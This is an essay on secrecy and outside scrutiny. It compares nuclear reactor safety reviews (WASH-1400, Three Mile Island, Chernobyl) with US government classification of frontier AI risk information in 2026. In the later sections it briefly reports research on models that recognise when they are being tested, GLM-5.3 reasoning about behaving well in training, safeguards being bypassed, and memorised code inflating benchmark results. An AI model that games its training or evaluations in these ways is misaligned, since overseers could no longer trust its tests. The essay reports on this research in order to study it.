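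They also criticized how the study treated failures with a common cause. In the example above, the two pumps fail independently. If bad maintenance disables both at once in one of every 1,000 attempts to use them, the chance of losing both rises from one in 10,000 to about 11 in 10,000. A small error about how failures are connected can therefore matter more than the quality of the pumps. Other simplifications made the risk look too high. For example, the study gave operators little credit for improvising in an emergency, as they had during the Browns Ferry fire of 1975.

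Anyone could read the final WASH-1400 report, so secrecy did not prevent people from checking it. But Lewis and colleagues called it "inscrutable" because even experts struggled to follow a calculation from beginning to end, and they found that the original reviews had been inadequate. Most politicians and members of the public read only the executive summary, which did not adequately describe the harm from accidents or the uncertainty of the estimates. In January 1979 the commission withdrew its endorsement of the summary and accepted that nobody should use the study's risk figures uncritically, but it continued to support the method.

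The reviewers' most useful observation was that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had not adjusted its research or rules enough to reflect WASH-1400's finding that small leaks and human error were important. Six months after they reported, a small leak and human error caused the meltdown at Three Mile Island. The plant's main supply of water to its steam generators failed, and a relief valve opened and then stuck open. An indicator in the control room led the operators to think the valve had closed, and they cut back the emergency cooling while water was still escaping.

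The accident restored the study's reputation, as Wellock notes, but it is less clear that the estimate of one in 20,000 was right. American power reactors had run for roughly 500 years in total by then, which at the estimated rate would have given about a 2.5 percent chance of a meltdown. That one happened anyway suggests the estimate was too low, though a single accident cannot prove it. Robert Budnitz, a member of the Lewis group who later ran the commission's research office, said in 2015 that the study had missed no important type of accident and that its frequencies were more or less right.

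Some insiders had received a much more specific warning. In September 1977 the same kind of valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators there also cut back emergency cooling. The reactor was running at low power and escaped damage. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which had designed both reactors, warned colleagues that the same mistake at higher power could uncover the core. The company did not send its customers new instructions before the Three Mile Island accident. Other operators needed this warning most, though outside critics might also have used it.

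### The Soviet RBMK

The RBMK was a Soviet reactor that used graphite to slow its neutrons and water to cool its fuel. The water also absorbed some neutrons. If it boiled into steam, more neutrons remained to split uranium, so the power could rise and boil more water. In the usual American designs, the water itself slows the neutrons, and losing it stops the chain reaction.

Another flaw was in the control rods, which operators lower into a reactor to absorb neutrons and reduce its power. Each main RBMK rod had a graphite section about 4.5 meters long hanging below the absorbing part. When the rod was fully raised, this section sat in the middle of the seven-meter core, with about 1.25 meters of water above it and 1.25 meters below. When the rod came down, the graphite first pushed the water out of the bottom of the channel. Because graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water, the power there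 briefly went up. This did little harm if many rods were already partly inserted, but if nearly all were raised, the emergency shutdown could make the reactor's power surge. The rods took about 18 seconds to go all the way in.

Soviet specialists had two clear warnings. On 30 November 1975, operators at the Leningrad plant were restarting a reactor after a shutdown when the power surged in one part of the core. At least one fuel channel broke, and radioactivity escaped. Specialists recommended weakening the effect of steam on the reactor's power and improving the control rods, but the designers made only limited changes. In 1983, tests on new reactors at Ignalina, in Lithuania, and at Chernobyl showed that inserting the rods could at first increase the power.

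In 1992 a group of experts advising the International Atomic Energy Agency reviewed what had happened to these warnings and found that Chernobyl's operators did not know the nature and causes of the Leningrad accident, because the organizations running Soviet plants shared so little information. The ministry that built nuclear weapons ran Leningrad, while the ministry that supplied electricity ran Chernobyl. The RBMK's chief designer did tell the plants about the 1983 tests and promised to correct the rods. But he had not done so by 1986, and the plants left the precautions he suggested out of their operating instructions.

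Those instructions did require a minimum number of rods, or their equivalent, to remain in the core, but they did not explain that breaking this rule could make an emergency shutdown dangerous. Early on 26 April 1986, during a safety test, the operators at Chernobyl's fourth reactor had far fewer rods in place than the rule required. They pressed the shutdown button, and within seconds the power surged and the reactor exploded. Experts still disagree about how much of the surge the rods caused.

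The operators broke rules and ran the reactor in a dangerous condition, but they might have behaved differently if they had known why the rules mattered. Secrecy was more harmful here than in the American cases because it kept a known danger from the people running the reactor. The organizations that designed the RBMK also had a conflict of interest, since they had great influence over judgments about its safety, and no independent Soviet critics could force them to answer questions in public.

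Foreigners could identify only some of the RBMK reactor's flaws. British engineers who assessed it in the 1970s criticized its tendency to gain power as it lost water, which they could work out from the basic design. They would have needed detailed drawings or test results to find the fault in the control rods.

In Vienna in August 1986, Soviet officials gave foreign experts an account of the accident that mostly blamed the operators and left out the earlier evidence about the rods. The International Atomic Energy Agency's advisers largely accepted it at first, but in 1992, after a Soviet commission had reexamined the accident, they put much more weight on the reactor's design. By then engineers had modified the remaining RBMKs to weaken the effect of steam, correct the rods and shut the reactors down faster, much as specialists had recommended after the accident at Leningrad.

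## What information about frontier AI risk does the US government now keep secret?

In December 2026 the US government was examining powerful AI models before their release and had published very little about how it did so. It had classified some records and withheld others on different legal grounds. AI companies had also kept some discoveries to themselves after consulting officials. The table shows the position on 7 December.

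| Information | Status | Ground or reason |
|---|---|---|
| The tests of a model's hacking ability | Classified | Executive order of 2 June 2026 |
| The score at which a model qualifies for review | Classified, shared with some developers | Same order |
| The seven-page framework for the reviews | Unpublished since August; claimed as classified on 30 October | National security, cybersecurity law, internal advice |
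| The "trusted partners" who get early access to models | Claimed as classified on 30 October | National security, cybersecurity law, business secrets |
| A draft order discussing the legal basis for the reviews | Withheld, with no claim that it is classified | Internal and legal advice |
| What the National Security Agency found in unreleased models | Undisclosed, formal status unknown | None given |
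| Details of cryptographic weaknesses that AI companies found | Unpublished, formal status unknown | Risk of attacks |
| Proposed limits on AI cryptography research | Unpublished, shared with AI companies | None given |
| A model's accurate answers about secret weapon designs | Restricted Data | Atomic Energy Act |

### The order and the framework

President Trump signed the order, "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security", on 2 June. Mondaq, which republishes articles by law firms, traces the order to new models that could find and exploit serious software flaws on their own, including Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber. The administration had generally resisted regulating AI. Less than two weeks before the signing, according to O'Brien of the Associated Press, Trump had postponed a White House ceremony because he worried that a similar policy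 could weaken America's technological lead.

Under the order, officials use classified tests to measure a model's hacking ability. A model that scores above a classified threshold becomes a "covered frontier model", a term the order does not publicly define. The government then asks the developer for up to 30 days of access to the model. After that, the developer can release it to "trusted partners", a selected group who get it before the public does. The Federation of American Scientists, which veterans of the Manhattan Project helped to found, points out that the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The NSA is the government's main agency for breaking codes and intercepting communications.

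Developers take part voluntarily. The order's text, which Fortune (2026) quoted, rules out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

The government has obvious reasons to keep the tests secret. They might reveal what the NSA knows about breaking into computers, and a developer that had seen the questions could train a model to do well or badly on them. But the framework that explains how the reviews work was supposed to cover confidentiality, cybersecurity, the risk of leaks by insiders, intellectual property and what the government may do with a model while it has access, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The government could probably publish most of that without revealing the test questions.

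The White House finished the framework by its deadline of 1 August. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. On 4 August White House staff went over the final version with companies. According to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), three people familiar with the discussions said that only participating companies would get the details. On 10 September CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* that the framework was still unpublished.

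The White House does not seem to have explained this decision at the time. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, called it "baffling". A columnist at Semafor partly defended it, arguing that the process mainly gives the government a head start on new tools for cyberattack and defense, which it would want to keep private anyway. He also suspected that the framework contained little worth hiding, because nobody yet knows how to certify a model as safe.

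The White House was more open about a separate agreement. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord in September on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. Unlike the unpublished framework, which concerns what the government does with the companies' models, the accord concerns how the companies run themselves.

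### Protect Democracy's lawsuit

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against abuses of executive power, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August. It also asked which companies were taking part and what legal authority the government was relying on. On 1 September it sued two White House offices, the Commerce Department and the Treasury.

*Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) set out the group's complaint that the executive branch was choosing which companies could release their products, without oversight from Congress or outside experts. The lawsuit called the arrangement a "secret de facto regulatory regime", according to Law360's *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review*. That claim went beyond the public evidence in September, because the order describes a process that any company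 can decline.

The first release came within two weeks. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy produced 132 pages and blacked out nearly everything on them. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, could learn little except that the office's director, Michael Kratsios, and the government's chief technology officer, Ethan Klein, had been part of the conversation. On 15 September the two sides told the court that Protect Democracy had narrowed its request to four things:

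- the text of the framework
- the identity of the trusted partners
- the legal authority for the reviews and for GOLD EAGLE, a related government clearinghouse
- the terms on which AI companies take part in GOLD EAGLE

On 30 October the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity, refused to release any of the 30 records it had found, 60 pages in all, but supplied an index with a short description of each. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* noted that the refusal came despite an agreement the government had made with the group in September. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarized the office's letter and the index, which are the fullest official explanation of the secrecy so far.

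One record is the framework itself, a seven-page document dated 31 July. The office withheld it under three of the act's exemptions. Exemption 1 covers classified information, and according to the letter, disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". Exemption 3 covers information that another law protects, in this case the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. Exemption 5 covers internal deliberations, legal advice and communications with the president.

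The use of Exemption 1 is surprising because Constantin had reported in August that the framework was not classified, and Axios had pointed out that the order classified the tests and the threshold but not the framework. The exemption applies only to properly classified information, so either some of the framework was classified from the start or officials classified it later. Executive Order 13526, President Obama's 2009 order on ordinary classification, allows officials to classify a document even after someone has requested it, provided that a senior official takes part in the decision.

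Exemption 5 looks like a weaker ground for withholding the framework. Courts have long held that an agency cannot use the protection for internal deliberation to hide a policy it has adopted and is applying. The government may do better by arguing that the framework was a communication with the president.

Exemption 5 fits another of the records much better. That record is a 24 May draft of the executive order Trump signed nine days later, and it includes discussion with the Justice Department's lawyers. The government cited it as the record that covers the legal authority for the reviews. It withheld the draft under Exemption 5 alone, so the public cannot see the program's legal basis, even though the government has not claimed that this part is a national security secret.

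The other 28 records are messages telling AI companies which trusted partners could have early access to a model. The office said it had derived these names from confidential customer lists, and it also cited Exemption 4, which protects business secrets. The index listed no terms for taking part in GOLD EAGLE.

Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on these claims by 6 November. Judges can inspect the classified records themselves, but they usually defer to the government on national security.

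### The NSA's reviews of unreleased models

On 6 December Axios's chief executive reported in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the government was doing more than it had admitted (VandeHei, 2026). He wrote that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and sometimes slows them down, and that the administration had "rejected or pulled back several models".

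He did not name the models or their developers, or explain what the officials had objected to. His sources are anonymous, and no other outlet seems to have confirmed the rejections. The general claim is plausible, because the June order had already put the NSA's director in charge of deciding which models to review. It is unclear whether the rejections happened under the voluntary framework or some other arrangement.

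If the report is right, the word "voluntary" is misleading. The order doesn't let the government forbid a release, but a company may not feel free to ignore an agency's objections when the same government buys its products and can investigate it. Allen notes that the administration had already retaliated against an AI company for insisting on limits to the use of its technology. A company might also agree with the NSA that its model is too dangerous to release.

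VandeHei thinks the government is being sensible, partly because the NSA is the only federal agency with the skills and staff to test the best models, but he could not fully explain why the government keeps the reviews quiet. The NSA's findings are probably classified, since they come from an intelligence agency's work. The government could still announce how many models it had reviewed or how many it had asked developers to hold back.

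### The pause in cryptography research

The same article described private talks that had begun in the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the government that their models were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. The companies had not broken it but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause the work. Some intelligence officials feared that China would steal the results.

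The public learned of this in stages. On 30 November The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI had paused some cryptography research. On 2 December the NSA urged everyone to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, which is encryption designed to withstand quantum computers, and mentioned private disclosures from AI companies. Separately that day, the NSA and two other government bodies said there was no "immediate and widespread threat". *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that the mixed messages left even security experts struggling to judge the danger. Bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, fell sharply, and one official assured the public that "People don't need to hoard food."

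The *New York Times* reported on 3 December that the NSA had asked for the pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic. Two days later, in a joint statement published by Anthropic (2026), the companies said that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said they had reported the weaknesses to the government and consulted it closely about what to disclose and when. They had restricted access to the findings and were not publishing their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries. They added that the weaknesses did not affect the official post-quantum standards and posed no immediate threat to the public.

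The statement did not mention a pause. It used the present tense to describe testing models' cryptographic abilities, called such work best practice, and cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. Someone who read only this statement would probably have assumed the research was continuing. The statement may still be accurate, because a company could stop looking for new ways to attack encryption but keep testing models before release.

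Reuters published a more detailed account on 6 December, reprinted by Geo News as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). Two anonymous sources said that Google had also paused its cryptography research, which had come to a near standstill in November. One of them said that Anthropic's had been on hold since October. Anthropic and Google did not respond to Reuters' questions, and VandeHei, writing the same day, thought it unclear whether every company had complied.

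The sources also told Reuters that the NSA was considering much stricter rules. People in the AI industry would need government security clearances for sensitive cryptography work, and the NSA would get a first look at any significant finding. The rules would also limit how ordinary customers could use commercial models to search for weaknesses. The NSA had shown its proposals to AI companies. Reuters could not establish whether they would be binding, how widely they would apply or which agency would enforce them.

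Governments often require clearances for secret work they pay for, as the AEC did with its contractors, but have rarely required them for privately funded mathematics. AI companies employ many foreigners and would need exemptions to keep them on the work. One source said some foreign cryptographers might be forbidden to see their own results. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, accepted that the government should decide "who sees what when" in this field. Christopher Soghoian, a cybersecurity expert, predicted that the effort would fail because foreign companies would do the research instead.

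So far the government has treated hazard information about these weaknesses differently from design information. It told the public that there was a problem and what to do about it, but neither it nor the companies published the details an attacker would need. That is better than what the AEC did in March 1954. But the warning did not come until December, although the companies had been talking to the government since the summer.

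### Nuclear weapons and Restricted Data

The secrecy rules are much older for one AI risk, that a model will reveal nuclear weapons secrets. The Atomic Energy Act's definition of Restricted Data makes no exception for data that a computer produces. If a model correctly describes a secret feature of a warhead, its answer appears to be Restricted Data as soon as the model produces it. It should not matter whether the model found the fact in its training data or worked it out, but no court seems to have ruled on this.

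The rule makes it hard to test what a model knows about nuclear weapons. An AI company can ask its model how to build a warhead, but staff without clearances usually cannot judge whether the answer is right, and someone who does know cannot simply tell them. The Department of Energy tells people with clearances not to comment on whether public claims about classified subjects are accurate, because a guess about a weapon is much more useful once an expert has confirmed it.

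Anthropic therefore leaves these tests to the National Nuclear Security Administration, the Energy Department agency that looks after the country's nuclear weapons. In its 2025 safety report on Claude Opus 4, Anthropic wrote that the agency shared only high-level measurements and guidance, and that Anthropic did not publish the results. The same report gave detailed results for tests on biological weapons. Biology has no equivalent of Restricted Data, so a company can decide how much to reveal.

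Publishing only a model's overall score could still help someone design a weapon. The score contains no designs, but users would learn from a high one that they could trust the model's answers. Someone designing a weapon with a model that got 30 percent of questions about warheads right would have to check everything, whereas with a score of 95 percent they could rely on most of what it said. Publishing only the low scores would not solve the problem, because people would then infer that an unpublished score was high.

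Results about safeguards are easier to publish. In August 2025 Anthropic and the nuclear agency announced that they had built a filter to tell worrying conversations about nuclear technology from harmless ones, and that it was right 96 percent of the time in early tests. Outsiders can learn from this how well the filter worked on those examples, but not how much the model knows about weapons, so they cannot judge how much harm the filter's mistakes could do.

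### Can the government classify private AI research?

Outside the nuclear field, the government's power over private research is much weaker. Under Executive Order 13526, officials can classify information only if the government owns it, controls it, produced it or had it produced. If NSA staff test a private company's model, the government can classify the results because it produced them. The results belong to the company when it runs the same test with its own staff and money. Sending the NSA a copy probably does not change that, unless the company has agreed to keep the information secret.

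Other laws fill part of the gap. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the government forbid an inventor to disclose what is in a patent application, even if the work was entirely private. In 1978 the NSA used it against George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin who had invented an encryption device, but the government lifted the order after a public outcry. The act does little to stop a researcher who publishes without seeking a patent. Export controls can require a license before a company shares certain technology with foreigners, including its own foreign employees, but they generally do not apply to research that is already public.

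A law or order that went further would face First Amendment objections. Courts are especially hostile to prior restraint, stopping somebody from publishing instead of punishing them afterward. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War. In 1978 Justice Department lawyers advised the White House that it was unconstitutional to make private researchers get a license before publishing ideas about cryptography.

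The government lost a similar argument in 1999, when a federal appeals panel ruled for Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who wanted to publish an encryption program without a license. The court withdrew that decision so that more judges could rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before they did. The case therefore left no binding precedent. A trained AI model is also less clearly speech than a research paper is.

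The government's best precedent for blocking publication is the 1979 court order against *The Progressive*'s hydrogen bomb article. Howard Morland, who wrote the article, had no security clearance and worked from public sources and interviews. The judge blocked it anyway because he thought it might help another country build the bomb sooner. But he was enforcing a law that Congress had written for nuclear weapons, and Congress has passed no such law for AI. No higher court ever decided whether the nuclear law was constitutional.

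The clearances the NSA is considering could avoid much of this difficulty. People who receive a clearance sign an agreement not to disclose classified information, and courts enforce such promises strictly. In 1980 the Supreme Court let the government take the profits from a former CIA officer's book because he had broken a promise to submit it for review, even though the government did not claim that the book contained secrets. An AI researcher who refused to sign would keep the right to publish, but might lose their job if the company had agreed to use only cleared staff.

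## Would classifying frontier AI risk information weaken outside scrutiny?

The argument that it would has five premises:

1. Outsiders find errors that insiders miss, or push insiders to act on errors they already know about.
2. To do this, outsiders need information that AI companies or the government hold.
3. Classification would take that information away from them.
4. Experts with security clearances could not fully replace the outsiders by reviewing the information in private.
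5. Weaker scrutiny would do more harm than the secrecy prevents.

The first four premises are enough to show that classification would weaken outside scrutiny. Concluding that the government should publish the information also requires the fifth, which is harder to establish and almost certainly false for some information, such as a working method for breaking into a bank's computers.

### Errors that outsiders have found

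In the nuclear cases, outsiders found some errors themselves, such as the underestimate of cancer deaths in the draft of WASH-1400, but in the cooling hearings they mostly publicized doubts that insiders already had. There is now some similar evidence about AI.

In May 2026, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, published a review of Anthropic's argument that its model Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development (METR, 2026). Anthropic's evidence included a survey about how its staff used the model. METR found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no", that the sample was too small, and that people tend to answer such surveys inaccurately. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before fully automating it.

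METR wrote that it would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. It accepted the conclusion because its own tests and the lack of public reports of the model automating any important field supported it. The outside reviewers had found errors, but none that changed the conclusion.

METR was only partly an outsider. According to its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic had shown it unpublished documents, including a version of an earlier report with five passages missing from the public one. AI companies also give METR free use of their models, so METR depends on the goodwill of the companies it examines. This supports the second premise, since a complete outsider could not have done the same review.

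### Dangerous methods

A method for breaking into computers or defeating encryption is design information, and publishing it can directly help criminals. But cryptographers, standards bodies and software maintainers need such methods too, because they cannot fix a weakness they do not understand.

HAWK, a digital signature scheme, shows how this can work. Such schemes let a computer check who sent a message and whether anyone has altered it. A large quantum computer could break most of the schemes now in use, so the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, is running an open competition for replacements. HAWK's designers included researchers at Leiden University and Centrum Wiskunde & Informatica, a Dutch research institute, according to Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026). Experts had examined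 HAWK for two years without finding a serious flaw.

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how one researcher and the model Claude Mythos Preview found one in about 60 hours, at a cost of roughly $100,000. The researcher was not an expert in the relevant mathematics. HAWK's security depends on a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions, and the model found a symmetry in it that nobody had exploited. For the smallest version of HAWK, the expected work of recovering a secret key fell from 2^64 steps to 2^38:

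2^64 / 2^38 = 2^26 ≈ 67 million

The Hacker News (2026), a computer security news site, reported that Anthropic's published code takes about 3 hours and 42 minutes on a large server to recover a key of this size. If each step took the same time, the older attack would have taken about 28,000 years on the same machine. Larger keys remained impractical to break, but the designers would have had to double the key size to restore the intended security, which would have removed much of HAWK's appeal.

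Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June and gave advance copies to the US government and industry partners. It published the attack on 28 July and announced it on NIST's public mailing list. The designers withdrew HAWK the next day.

That one-day gap exaggerates the effect of publication, because the designers had already known about the attack for at least four weeks. Private disclosure gave them time to check it, and publication let everyone else check it too. As early as 29 July, a cryptographer explained on the blog Cryptography Engineering (2026) that this result was very different in quality from a second one, an attack on a weakened form of the widely used AES cipher. Anthropic said that its attack did not affect the other candidates in the competition, and the designers of those candidates could test that claim because they had the method.

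Outside checking may become more valuable as models produce more results. Two Anthropic researchers needed nearly a month to become confident in the AES attack, which the model had found in a week. The company wrote that it was reaching the limits of its knowledge. An agency that classified such findings would have to check them all with its own cleared staff.

HAWK was an easy case for openness because nobody was using it yet. If a model broke the encryption that banks use, publishing the method immediately could help thieves for months while engineers replaced the encryption. For this reason, Anthropic and OpenAI have withheld the details of the more recent weaknesses behind the cryptography pause. Classifying such a method for a limited time would reduce outside scrutiny, but would probably do less harm than publishing it.

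### Estimates of risk

An estimate of how likely a model is to cause a catastrophe is hazard information. Apart from companies and officials, its main users now are academic researchers, evaluators such as METR, and the few members of the public who follow AI safety closely. Customers could also use it to decide how much to trust a model.

Most of these estimates would be of little use to an attacker. One exception would be an estimate of biological weapons risk that explained exactly which difficult step the model could help with, but a company can cut that passage and publish the rest. Anthropic did something similar with its report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would sabotage people's work. METR (2026) read an unredacted copy in March and discussed the redactions in its public review.

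If the government classified the whole estimate and announced only that the risk was "very low", outsiders could not check whether the reasoning supported that conclusion. In its May review, METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, but the survey Anthropic used was weak evidence for it. Someone who saw only the conclusion would have had no reason to object, and Anthropic could have used the same kind of survey to clear a later, more dangerous model.

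### Test results and incidents

Anyone can download GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. On 15 October 2026, two researchers at Apollo Research, a lab that tests whether AI models deceive people, reported that the model occasionally reasoned about how its actions would affect its own training (Højmark and Newman, 2026, *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*). For example, it sometimes reasoned that misbehaving now could make later versions more likely to misbehave. The researchers noticed this while reading records of routine tests, none of which mentioned training or future models.

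In these examples, GLM-5.3 seemed to be protecting goals it thought its developers wanted. A model with bad goals could reason the same way. It could behave well throughout training so that its developers would see nothing to correct, then pursue its own goals after release. Højmark and Newman did not find GLM-5.3 doing this, but they found an ability a model would need to do it.

Højmark and Newman could only guess where the habit came from, because they had the finished model but could not see how it was trained. They based their guess on OpenAI's published research about its own models, which had developed elaborate reasoning about tests and rewards during training. They urged developers to disclose any similar reasoning they find, and argued that testing only the finished model is not enough.

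Others examined GLM-5.3 and found different problems. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past the model's safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of attempts. A US government center published its own assessment of the model's hacking ability. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that the security firm Irregular gave the model 13 simulated attacks to carry out, and that the model refused none of them and completed three at least once.

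In a separate experiment, Irregular planted flaws in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In about 80 percent of the successful runs that researchers examined, the model's memory of the original code had helped it, so it may have looked better at discovering flaws than it was. Irregular had seen the same behavior in closed models, which the public can use but not download.

The government's classified hacking tests could have the same defect if they are built on public code, and outsiders can't find out whether the NSA has allowed for it. But Irregular's result also supports keeping the test questions secret, although it doesn't support hiding how the government designs and scores the tests.

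Tests of a model's motives are even less reliable. In November, three researchers in METR's *Notes* compared 19 tests of whether models behave well with 36 tests of ability, and found that recent models could increasingly distinguish them. Models often detected that their surroundings looked fake. Ivanov, a commenter on an AI safety forum, pointed to an example in Anthropic's safety report on Claude Opus 4.6. Apollo had early access to the model in January but could not properly judge its motives because the model recognized tests so often. Someone who learned only that the model had passed its tests would have been misled.

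Incident reports help other developers, who run similar systems and may have the same accident. OpenAI published a short report on a breach of its own infrastructure on 19 July, during a hacking evaluation called ExploitGym. METR investigated how AI agents behaved in a hacking incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. If the government classified such reports, it could still warn developers privately, but those warnings would have to reach everyone who needs them. The systems that should have warned the operators at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl failed to reach them.

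### The pace of AI research

The pace of AI progress is hazard information because it affects how much time people have to test each model and prepare for the next. If AI systems are doing much of the research, progress could speed up suddenly.

Outsiders have usually had to estimate this from limited information. Anthropic had said that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as before AI. In July 2026 a METR researcher combined that figure with standard economic assumptions and estimated that AI coding tools had made individual researchers more than twice as productive. Epoch AI, a research group, studied four measures of model capabilities and found that progress on three had accelerated around the time companies introduced reasoning models. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities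 most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure, even in public models.

OpenAI gave outsiders much better data on 22 November, when its chief scientist published the perplexity of the company's models since GPT-3.5 (Pachocki 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). Developers first train a model to predict the next piece of text. Perplexity measures how uncertain the model is when predicting text it has not seen, so a lower number is better. A perplexity of 4 means the model is, on average, as unsure as someone choosing among four equally likely options.

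Two days later, METR calculated how fast the numbers were falling. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, used the logarithm of perplexity for 13 models. It had fallen by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, perplexity itself changed like this over a year:

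before: e^−0.022 ≈ 0.978, a fall of about 2 percent

after: e^−0.156 ≈ 0.856, a fall of about 14 percent

METR had not found an error, and OpenAI's own researchers could presumably see the bend in their graph, but METR's calculation gave everyone else a number to argue about. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026), a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, soon complained that METR had left out an obvious explanation. OpenAI had struggled for two years to scale up this stage of training, and its president had described a model finished around March as two years of research paying off at once. On this view, the bend comes from delayed gains arriving together, so it doesn't show that AI has sped up the research.

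Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies existential risk, worried that the shape of the graph might be an artifact of the measurement, according to *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Mowshowitz thought this unlikely but noted that OpenAI had used a small amount of test data. It is also unclear whether OpenAI corrected for a change in how its models divide text into pieces, but that change came with GPT-4o in 2024, so it would not easily explain a bend in 2026.

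Perplexity also doesn't capture the later stage of training, in which models learn to solve problems by trial and error. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had about the same perplexity but scored 127 and 149 on an index of ability. On 5 December METR researchers suggested that some models make better use of longer answers than others, which might also explain why the trend in perplexity had bent while two indexes of ability had not, according to Techkoll, a Swedish technology site, in *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

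The day before, Anthropic had published its own curve. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, wrote that companies rarely share this kind of data and that he was sharing Anthropic's in return. Within two weeks, one company's disclosure had led to an independent calculation, several rival explanations and a disclosure by a competitor. Nobody has settled why progress sped up, but outsiders could not have debated it if the government had classified the numbers.

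### The case for secrecy

Misuse is a more serious problem with AI than it was with reactors. A country that stole the plans for a nuclear plant still had to build one, whereas a criminal can copy a hacking method in seconds. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it gave access only to selected organizations that defend computer systems. These organizations found more than 10,000 flaws in important software, according to Fasano and colleagues. Five months later, GLM-5.3, which had weak safeguards, gave similar abilities to anyone who could run it. Restricting access to Anthropic's model had given defenders a five-month head start, which they used well.

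However, Anthropic got that head start by limiting who could use the model. It announced the model and described what it could do, so defenders everywhere knew what to expect. This example supports limiting access to models and keeping methods secret, but not concealing how dangerous a model is.

Rival states and companies can also learn from numbers that look harmless. OpenAI's graph showed competitors that the first stage of training was improving quickly again after almost three years of little change. That would be useful to a rival deciding where to spend billions of dollars, even though the graph contained no instructions for training a model. American physicists kept their graphite measurement from Germany in 1940 for a similar reason. Pachocki acknowledged that publishing would give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, but thought shared safety measures were more urgent.

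A defender of secrecy can add that outsiders do not need to see everything if cleared experts can. Those experts would see more than any member of the public does now. If Axios is right that the NSA has gotten companies to hold back several models, the agency's reviewers also have more influence than METR, which can only publish its opinion.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is a good test of private review. Anthropic gave METR extensive access to judge how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the redactions were aimed at "removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, say whether they depended on redacted material, and list important evidence it could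 not discuss.

Readers therefore learned what METR thought but could not check most of its reasons. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's main graph in several ways to see which explanations fitted, and noted that METR had not been free to share much of the relevant data. nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), offered a different reading. OpenAI's progress had roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's had done the same in late 2025. Anthropic might simply have adopted the same technique later, in which case the speedup would be little evidence of AI doing research. METR had seen evidence that might settle this, but it wrote that much of the evidence was open to several interpretations. A wider range of readers would be most useful for evidence of that kind.

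Review by cleared experts would probably be more restrictive than METR's review. METR negotiated a right to say when redactions mattered, while cleared experts would need the government's permission to publish anything based on classified material. They might also have to stop commenting on claims that were already public, as people with nuclear clearances do. The government could then reduce outside scrutiny by giving clearances to the best outside experts. Those experts might also have little influence, as the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards found when it asked for more research on emergency cooling.

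The fourth premise is true only in a limited form, because private review can still catch errors. Experts with security clearances could do much of the technical checking that outsiders would otherwise do. But they could not show the public how strong the evidence was, and they would have trouble forcing an unwilling agency to act.

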